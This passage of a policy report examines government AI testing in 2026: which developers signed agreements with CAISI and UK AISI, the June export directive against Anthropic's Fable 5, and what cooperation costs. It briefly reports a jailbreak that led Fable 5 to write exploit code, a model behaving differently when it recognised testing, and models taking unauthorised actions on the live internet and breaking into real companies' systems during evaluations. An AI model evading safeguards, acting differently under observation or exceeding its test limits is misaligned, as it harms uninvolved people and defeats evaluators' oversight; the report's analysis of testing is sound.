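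The halt was not complete. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and joint advice on AI incidents in October, but neither assessed a new American model. CAISI may have had good security reasons for its silence about American models, but a tester that reports only on foreign competitors will look like an advocate for its own country's industry.

CAISI also had limited influence with officials, whose trust a signatory might most expect to win. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but the evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. Two years of cooperation with CAISI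 therefore gave Anthropic little protection when senior officials became alarmed.

In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on two anonymous former officials, though Reuters had reported in October that officials from the centre would move to that office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Nobody has published evidence that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to detect such a change while CAISI publishes so little. The Information's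 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to hand over key documents on the August framework, despite a September agreement with the group that had sued for them.

Others argue that working closer to the President could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It clearly needs both. Transformer describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but no power to make anyone in the government listen. An office closer to the President might have influenced the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, and developers would then have more reason to want its good opinion.

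The case on money is weaker, because Congress could provide it without any move towards the White House. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science and technology official, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its current budget, although he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. A legal basis would also make it harder for a future president to close the centre, which would help a developer that wants its test to still count in five years.

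If CAISI were closer to the President, its testing would probably be more useful to a developer that needs to reassure the administration, and less useful to one that wants to convince foreign customers or the public, particularly Democrats.

### UK AISI over the same months

While CAISI published little, UK AISI kept publishing, from its tests of Mythos Preview in the spring to the Zero Energy results in December. In August it disclosed the unauthorised actions that models had taken during its own evaluations. That disclosure was embarrassing for the institute, so it is good evidence that UK AISI will publish bad news.

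UK AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Being close to a head of government evidently doesn't stop a tester from publishing, but the British government may find it easier to tolerate criticism of American companies. UK AISI has never devoted a post to testing a Gemini model, and Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London. That could easily be a coincidence, but outsiders can't check because neither the institute nor the company publishes a full list of tests.

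Transformer found that the OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that list UK AISI's discoveries include none from CAISI. UK AISI may have found more, or CAISI's findings may be too sensitive to publish. Either way, an American company that wants to show the public that a government has examined its model currently gets more from UK AISI than from CAISI, its own government's institute.

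## Which developers signed, which held back, and why

Government testing offered every frontier developer early findings, expert help and perhaps a better reputation, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI about 20 months before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did. Meta had announced no agreement by early December 2026. Comparing these companies may show which benefits mattered to them and whether something else persuaded the later signers.

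### The record of signatures

Neither institute publishes a full list of its agreements. In the table, "none known" means that neither side has announced an agreement, though a private one may exist. The Bletchley statement is a short, non-binding text from the November 2023 summit. In it, a group of governments and AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release.

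| Developer | United Kingdom | United States (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bletchley statement, 2023; tests known from o1, late 2024; memorandum, July 2025 | Agreement, August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Bletchley statement, 2023; tests known from June 2024; memorandum, February 2025 | Agreement, August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Bletchley statement, 2023; some early access reported by April 2024; memorandum, December 2025 | Agreement, May 2026 |
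| Microsoft | Bletchley statement, 2023; testing agreement, May 2026 | Agreement, May 2026 |
| xAI | Bletchley statement, 2023; no agreement known | Agreement, May 2026 |
| Meta | Bletchley statement, 2023; no agreement known | Hoped in June 2026 to sign "soon"; no signature known by early December |
| Amazon | Bletchley statement, 2023; no agreement known | None known |
| Mistral (France) | Bletchley statement, 2023; no agreement known | None known |
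| Cohere (Canada) | Unknown | None known |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers | None known | None known; CAISI has tested several of their models anyway |

Which companies count as holdouts depends on which ones count as frontier developers. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five signatories and described them as every major American lab. A month later Quartz, relaying a New York Times report, called Meta the only major American developer without an agreement. Neither account mentions Amazon, although it trains its own general-purpose models and supported the Bletchley statement. Journalists and officials probably did not think its models were strong enough to matter. Mistral and Cohere may have been overlooked for the same reason, or because an American security office has less reason to expect cooperation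 from foreign companies.

Signing is also a poor measure of cooperation. Google DeepMind was reportedly the first large developer to give UK AISI early access to a model, but it was the last of three companies to sign a memorandum with the UK government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed early with CAISI, just months after reports that they were keeping British testers waiting.

### Slow access in Britain after Bletchley

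The Bletchley statement left practical questions about testing open. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted UK AISI to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if it found a problem. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a good idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reportedly objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. That makes Meta's later absence from CAISI's list of partners more surprising.

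The delay probably had more to do with logistics than with refusal. UK AISI was a few months old, and companies had to work out how to give outsiders access to an unreleased model without losing control of it. Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within two months of the Politico report. Two of the companies that kept the institute waiting in April 2024 later worked with it most closely, so a slow start does not predict that a company will hold out.

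The episode also shows that companies could get credit for a promise well before they had to keep it. All four had appeared beside world leaders at Bletchley as supporters of government testing. Five months later, three of them had reportedly provided none of the early access the summit had led people to expect, and the worst consequence they faced was an unflattering article.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

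Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with the label "experimental" and without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies there had agreed to publish information on how they assess risks and to explain any role governments play.

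Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. Google had reportedly given the institute the model only after the March release. The company could defend this by arguing that the experimental version was a preview rather than a launch, but the public could already use the model, so testing it then could no longer keep them from encountering its flaws. The dispute arose partly because no published text defined "release".

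The government signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, less than four months after the letter. The complaints may have encouraged Google to show that it was cooperating. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed similar memoranda, and Google would have had commercial reasons to want one too.

### Three signatures on one day

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic revealed Mythos and a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Those reports cited Mythos as the catalyst, according to Tom's Hardware.

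The reports cannot have caused the signatures on their own, because three large companies do not negotiate agreements with a government in one day. But the companies were presumably talking to officials during April and may have known what the White House was considering before journalists did. Mythos could also have led to the signatures without any threat of regulation, because it gave companies a reason to want expert help with cyber risks and CAISI a reason to ask for access.

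The companies may have feared compulsory review, but the executive order of 2 June made review voluntary. Any company that signed in May to avoid a legal duty therefore committed itself just before the prospect of that duty disappeared, although the signatures may have strengthened David Sacks's argument that companies were already cooperating.

### Meta

In June 2026, The New York Times reported that officials were pressing Meta to sign. They did so by email, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), and the reports mention no penalty for refusing. Meta spokesman Francis Brennan told the newspaper that the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

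No announcement or press report of Meta signing had appeared by early December, more than five months later. It is more likely that the talks stalled, or that the August framework made them less urgent, than that Meta signed privately. CAISI has published so little since June that a new agreement could easily go unannounced, but Meta would have had an obvious reason to correct the widespread impression that it was the last holdout, and it has not publicly done so.

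Meta stayed in contact with the administration. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson confirming that Meta was invited to the White House meeting on 4 August. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then signed the White House accord on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign the accord. Meta was therefore willing to make a public safety commitment, and it chose one that lets a company hire its own examiner.

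Meta also uses outside testers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes work by Apollo Research on Muse Spark, the model Meta released that month. An external red team also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a new collaboration in which Irregular tested the model's hacking abilities. These tests are close substitutes for what UK AISI did for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, so Meta could reasonably have expected to gain less from signing.

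Government institutes that keep their test questions secret might still have obtained more reliable results. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then checked whether this changed the model's behaviour and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones whose materials were public.

Meta's figures suggest that the government had more to learn from testing Muse Spark's biology capabilities than its hacking capabilities. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of one set of public cyber challenges on its first attempt, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Muse Spark also completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. But it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in virology, and Meta judged that it probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical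 and biological threats before safeguards. The new federal review in the executive order covers only cyber, so CAISI would have been the more useful government tester.

### When Washington asked developers to hold back

The US government sometimes influences whether American developers share models with British testers. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

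The request is a likely reason for Anthropic's unexplained decision not to submit Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to keep the model from British officials. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied. Without the date of the request, outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic made the decision first.

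UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. This may be consistent with the official's account, because the request reportedly concerned the order of testing. If American officials had already examined Astra, OpenAI could have shared it with Britain and still followed the policy. Henry de Zoete, by then the director of UK AISI, cited the Astra test in a letter to a parliamentary committee and acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his claim that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models", which is weaker than claiming to test all of them.

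Reports also differ on how often Anthropic held back. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals within a month, while the other accounts identify only one, involving Mythos 5.1. The second refusal may be the same decision, reported again when the White House request became public.

The request came just after Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had used a trip to the United Nations to propose a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story but noted that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic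 had not immediately responded to requests for comment. It does not say whether UK AISI later received Mythos 5.1.

So a gap in a developer's record with UK AISI may reflect the American government's wishes rather than the developer's view of the tests. Likewise, an American company that resumes British testing may now have permission it previously lacked.

### Testing the explanations

A company's attitude to safety does not fully explain when it signed. Anthropic fits the explanation, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and it signed with CAISI before any law required it. But Google DeepMind, which has a long record of safety research, signed 20 months later, on the same day as xAI. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report at launch.

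Some developers may sign testing agreements because they sell to the government and want to please it. Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing across the federal government, fits this explanation. Amazon also sells the government a lot of cloud computing but has no known agreement. Anthropic's cooperation is harder to explain this way. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and officials set a six-month phase-out of its tools. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic had nevertheless renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. It may have hoped to win the government back, but if that counts as evidence, the explanation would fit any company that cooperates, whether its contracts were growing or disappearing.

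A developer that publishes its model weights has less reason to sign, because governments can test the model without an agreement. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years and signed nothing, which fits this explanation. But Muse Spark is closed, and Meta still had not signed in June. Two months may have been too short for Meta to finish negotiating, so Amazon is the better counterexample, since its main models, the Nova series, are closed and it has no known agreement.

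Some companies may have held back in 2024 because they had nothing worth testing. This would explain Microsoft, which mainly sold OpenAI's models then and did not release a large general-purpose model of its own until August 2025. Google, however, had been selling access to its Gemini models since late 2023, so its case needs another explanation. Meta's Muse Spark model also makes this explanation weaker for Meta after April 2026, at least in biology. The model's modest cyber scores may still have made both Meta and the government feel less urgency.

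The Next Web speculates that Meta may want to protect its newest designs because it is spending so much on them, and mentions a breach at the company that put training secrets at risk. Meta has not given this as a reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their secrets are at least as valuable. Secrecy could still be part of the explanation. Meta did give Apollo and Irregular access, so it may be comfortable with testers bound by its own contracts but wary of a government office that can bring in evaluators from other agencies.

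The May 2026 signatures fit well with the idea that developers sign because they expect regulation. Those of 2024 may even fit, since CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the week that California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. But Sam Altman had said weeks earlier that OpenAI was arranging early access for CAISI, and both companies kept their agreements after the governor vetoed the bill that September. Meta fits worst, because it faced the same prospect of a mandatory review in May 2026 as Google did and did not sign.

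Direct pressure explains why Meta said publicly that it hoped to sign, but no signature has appeared so far. Pressure does not explain the 2024 agreements, since there are no public reports that officials had to press OpenAI or Anthropic. Its clearest success came in September, when Anthropic apparently complied after the White House wanted it to withhold a model from testing.

### Wanting the benefits or avoiding a penalty

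A company that signs for the benefits should keep cooperating without being threatened, and should do more than the agreement requires. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly behaved this way. They signed with CAISI under President Biden and kept their agreements in 2025, when the new administration was hostile to AI regulation and probably would not have punished them for leaving. OpenAI also worked closely with UK AISI on its safeguards that summer, though a company that only wanted to avoid trouble could have offered much less.

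OpenAI's lobbying for CAISI is harder to interpret. Khaleej Times reported that in August 2026 the company asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists the central role in any cyber testing, but it may simply have wanted a tester that could not delay its releases.

Avoiding a penalty is a more plausible motive for the three companies that signed in May 2026. They had gone years without a CAISI agreement, then signed after Mythos, when a mandatory review was under discussion. Microsoft's case is less clear because it also signed with UK AISI, which cannot punish anyone. Microsoft may also have had commercial or political reasons for that agreement, since the British government is a customer and could become a regulator.

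If enough companies sign to convince the government that a voluntary scheme works, every developer escapes the threatened industry-wide rule, including those that did not sign. A holdout can therefore benefit from its rivals' signatures without accepting any of the obligations. This becomes harder as the number of holdouts falls. Once Meta was the only major American developer that had not signed, its absence was the most visible evidence against a voluntary system, and officials had only one company left to press.

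Meta does not seem to have faced any formal penalty for holding out. The two companies that the government restrained in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both signed agreements. The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models and told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called the OpenAI decision the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. Both companies' models had much stronger cyber abilities than Meta's Muse Spark, which probably explains the difference in treatment. Meta could face similar restrictions if it released an equally capable model, and it is not yet clear whether an agreement would help.

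With so few companies, even a perfect match between an explanation and the record would prove little. Five of the seven American-owned developers in the table have known agreements with CAISI. A trait assigned at random to five of the seven would exactly match those signatories one time in 21, and someone who tried seven unrelated traits of this kind would find at least one perfect match about 29% of the time. It is even harder to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed before the other three. A trait assigned at random to two of the five signatories would pick out that pair one time in ten, and at least one of seven such unrelated traits would do so about 52% of the time.

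The explanations are also hard to separate because they overlap. A company with a strong closed model is also likely to have government customers, valuable secrets and officials who want to see its work. And because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in the same round, after the same events, their signatures are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The record is more useful for showing that an explanation is incomplete. Amazon's position, for example, shows that selling to the government and keeping models closed are not enough to lead a company to sign.

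## What cooperation has cost developers

Meta and Amazon may have stayed out because they expected the drawbacks of cooperating with government testers to outweigh the benefits. Cooperation takes staff time and computing, and may delay a launch. Developers also worry about protecting their secrets and about what officials might do with a bad result. Anthropic's experience is the most useful guide to these larger risks, because it signed with CAISI in 2024 and two US departments took severe action against it in 2026.

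### Staff, computing and delay

No developer appears to have published what a government test costs it. The nearest figure concerns Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of attacks on the model's safeguards before launch. That total includes testing by the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff, so the government's share could be small.

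As a rough estimate, if a project like OpenAI's work with UK AISI in the summer of 2025 took four engineers three months, and each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, the staff would cost $1 million. A thousand of the most expensive test runs would add about $100,000 if the developer paid for them. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), so the whole test would cost about a millionth of Anthropic's value.

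Losing engineers' attention is probably a bigger burden for developers than paying their salaries. People who can help an evaluator attack the safeguards can also repair them, and both jobs need the most work just before a launch. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards against cyber misuse by moving staff from other teams.

Delay could cost far more than either. The 2024 tests apparently delayed neither launch, but the executive order's 30-day review could delay future ones. If the review runs alongside the company's own final checks, it may add no delay. If it comes after them, the company loses up to a month of sales in a market where models are soon replaced. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after about three months, so a 30-day delay would equal about a third of the time between the two releases.

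When the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company objected to the delay, saying that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the administration to replace these case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure. No published testing agreement provides for government requests to limit a model's release in this way.

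### Secrets and unprotected copies

When a developer reduces a model's safeguards for evaluators, it creates a version that criminals and foreign spies would want to steal. Legal protections for secrets cannot recover a stolen model. None of the published accounts of government tests mentions a theft.

A developer can also lose track of who is using its model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. It is unclear whether they were helping to test the model or using it for their own work. Anthropic may not have minded, since UK AISI openly works with the security agencies and an impressed agency could become a customer. But a company that thinks it is giving only a research institute access to its model should expect intelligence staff to use it too.

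### What triggered the directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

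Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). That reason does not explain why he acted that day or why he included citizens of allied countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, and that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

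Later statements from both sides point to a jailbreak. David Sacks wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

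The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some of its own older ones, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic gave her the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company's position.

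Officials and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company refused to act. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he would do neither. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concern. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday, mentioned an unspecified national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Officials said they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic. Both accounts could be partly true if the morning's talks were about a jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat until the afternoon.

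Two other explanations for the directive have much less support. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a Chinese-linked group had accessed the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the White House had never raised this with the company. TechSpot linked the directive to a reported exercise in which Mythos broke into nearly all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. It made the link because a senator had described the exercise the day before the directive. The reported official statements about the directive do not mention the exercise, so the timing may be a coincidence.

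### Whether government testing played a part

Anthropic says that the US government helped it test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Another account, from a source close to the company, who spoke to Axios, was only that officials received several notices of the launch date and did not object. The Axios account is more likely, since CAISI has no published power to approve a release.

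The best evidence that testing contributed to the directive comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and cited CAISI.

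Kessler did not name a test or a finding. CAISI could have assessed the Amazon report, but it would have had less than a day, because Amazon called officials on Thursday evening and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon. Kessler may instead have meant CAISI's earlier tests, or may only have been describing which office does such work. Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which fits the last reading best. Public evidence therefore does not show that Anthropic's testing agreement gave the government the finding it acted on.

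The government may have asked for the Amazon finding in another way. Nolan notes that one of Politico's sources said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at their request. Amazon needed no testing agreement to examine a public product, and any capable customer could have found the same jailbreak and reported it to the White House.

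### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as Anthropic put it (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 waited longer because the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, after about 18 days without the models. In the meantime, developers' automated work had stopped halfway through, and some companies had switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models.

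Testing clearly helped end the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards with and without it. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have done more to reassure officials than to improve security. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so the settlement still inconveniences customers.

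Lutnick described the government's role in terms a licensing authority would use, writing on X that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Anthropic agreed to cooperate further in exchange for its return. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said its technical staff would work alongside the evaluators. It also promised dedicated teams for joint research, a "significant" share of computing for government testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic may have wanted to do more anyway, but it was negotiating while its best products were unavailable.

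These promises are voluntary in form, but iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep them. Anthropic therefore risks losing access to its foreign customers if officials decide it isn't cooperating enough.

That threat may be weaker than it looks, because the department's legal authority is doubtful. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or source code, so it is not at all clear that Anthropic is exporting the model to them. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June. But Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties and Anthropic complied within hours, so a developer in the same position would probably comply before contesting the order.

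Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the episode could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Kessler, however, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the executive order. Both effects are plausible, and together they could lead a developer to submit its models for testing but volunteer as little else as possible.

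### The Pentagon's designation and the CAISI agreement

Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026 began in contract talks, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved in March to designate the company a supply chain risk, which affects the Pentagon's contractors as well as the Pentagon. President Trump told the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The company sued and had won at least one early ruling by mid-June, according to *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026).

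Anthropic had by then cooperated with CAISI for about a year and a half, but this did not prevent the designation. There was little reason it would, because the Pentagon's complaint was about what Anthropic would let the military do with Claude, which a safety test cannot settle. No public statement connects the designation to anything CAISI found.

The dispute did not end the testing either. Despite Trump's order, CAISI renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic by May and tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. Anthropic says it worked with several departments for ten weeks while they developed the June executive order. That work must have begun around 21 April, days after Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss the government's use of Mythos.

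The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in April while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company. The most likely explanation is that the agency wanted the model's hacking ability. Its use of Mythos is therefore weak evidence that testing earned Anthropic any goodwill, since the NSA might also have used an equally capable model from a company with no testing agreement.

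Cooperating with CAISI did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export control bureau. The commerce secretary signed the June directive. Kessler acknowledged that the directive did not go through an interagency review, so evaluators who knew Fable 5 well may not have had a formal chance to object.

Some goodwill appeared later that month, when an administration source told Axios that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government". Axios credited Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with helping calm the dispute. The improvement followed two weeks of direct negotiation with senior officials, and Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon when the controls ended. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had caused the June directive, and no published document contradicts him. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said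 he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic specifically or was just extremely hawkish.

Anthropic's relationship with the administration was unusually bad, so its experience alone can't show that goodwill with one agency never carries over to another. But OpenAI's experience also suggests that it doesn't, because officials restrained GPT-5.6 even though they were on better terms with the company.

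### Accidents during outside tests

A cyber test can also harm uninvolved people. The 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 took place on the live internet, outside the limits the institute had set for the models.

In 2026, models also broke into the systems of real companies during private tests run with Irregular, the firm that Meta used to examine Muse Spark. A developer that avoids the institutes because of their accidents would therefore still face the risk if it hired a contractor.

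The incident in UK AISI's report first affected people and companies who had not agreed to be involved and presumably had to work out what had happened to their systems. The testers lost some credibility. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was one of the two models in the report, had to spend staff time on changes afterwards.

Developers' own tests can go wrong too, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Nobody can tell from the number of incidents whether an institute, a contractor or a developer runs the safest tests, because none of them has published how many comparable runs it made without an accident.

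### Costs with and without an agreement

| Cost | What an agreement adds | What a developer would face without one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | Work for the institute's evaluators | Similar work for any private evaluator it uses |
| Exposure of models | Copies with reduced safeguards for government testers, possibly including intelligence staff | Copies for private testers; theft from its own systems |
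| Delay | Time for the institute to test, if this holds up the launch | Requests like the one over GPT-5.6 |
| Government restrictions | Officials may learn of a danger earlier | Customers, partners or rivals can report a flaw after release |
| Contract disputes | Nothing known | The same risk for any supplier to the government |
| Accidents | Harm during the institute's own tests | Harm during private or internal tests |

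The burdens that clearly come from an agreement are the smaller ones, and a wealthy developer can easily bear them. The largest recorded burden, the loss of two models for 18 days, came from a decision that officials could have made about a company with no agreement. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the government before release. If the administration holds to that, a developer with such a model would face government review whether or not it had signed with CAISI.

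The remaining drawback, that officials may stop a launch, is harder to judge. A developer that shows them a dangerous ability before release gives them that chance, when it might otherwise have sold the model for months before anyone noticed. But a flaw is easier to repair before customers depend on the product. Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks, and if a tester had found the Amazon technique in May, the company might have fixed it without taking anything offline. The government's testers, UK AISI and several private groups all attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and either none of them found the technique or none thought it serious enough to hold up the release.

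## How voluntary programmes performed in other industries

Developers have had testing agreements with CAISI for little more than two years, and only a handful of companies have signed, so the agreements are too few and too recent to show whether signing makes a developer safer. American agencies and trade associations have offered firms rewards for joining voluntary programmes since at least 1982, and researchers have measured some of the results across thousands of factories.

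### Why members can look better without improving

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join, a problem researchers call selection bias. Suppose five factories each release 10 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year, and five others making the same product each release 20. If the cleaner five join and nobody changes anything, members will pollute half as much as non-members. Selection bias can also hide a real effect. If the dirtier factories join because they have more to learn, or want to deflect criticism of a bad record, a programme that cuts their emissions may still look ineffective.

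Comparing changes over time removes some of the bias. If members cut their releases from 20 tonnes to 15 while similar non-members cut theirs from 20 to 17, the programme may have caused the extra two-tonne reduction. But the firms that joined may have been planning deeper cuts anyway. Some researchers therefore estimate how likely each firm was to join and adjust the comparison. This works best when some factor influences whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its performance, and such factors are rare.

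### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to pledge to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Participants received awards and favourable publicity, and faced no penalty for missing the targets. Not every company joined, but Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that those that did produced a large share of toxic emissions.

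Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that chemical firms had strong reasons to join, because they gained public recognition and might avoid legal liability and the cost of mandatory rules. After correcting for selection, Khanna and Damon found that the programme reduced releases.

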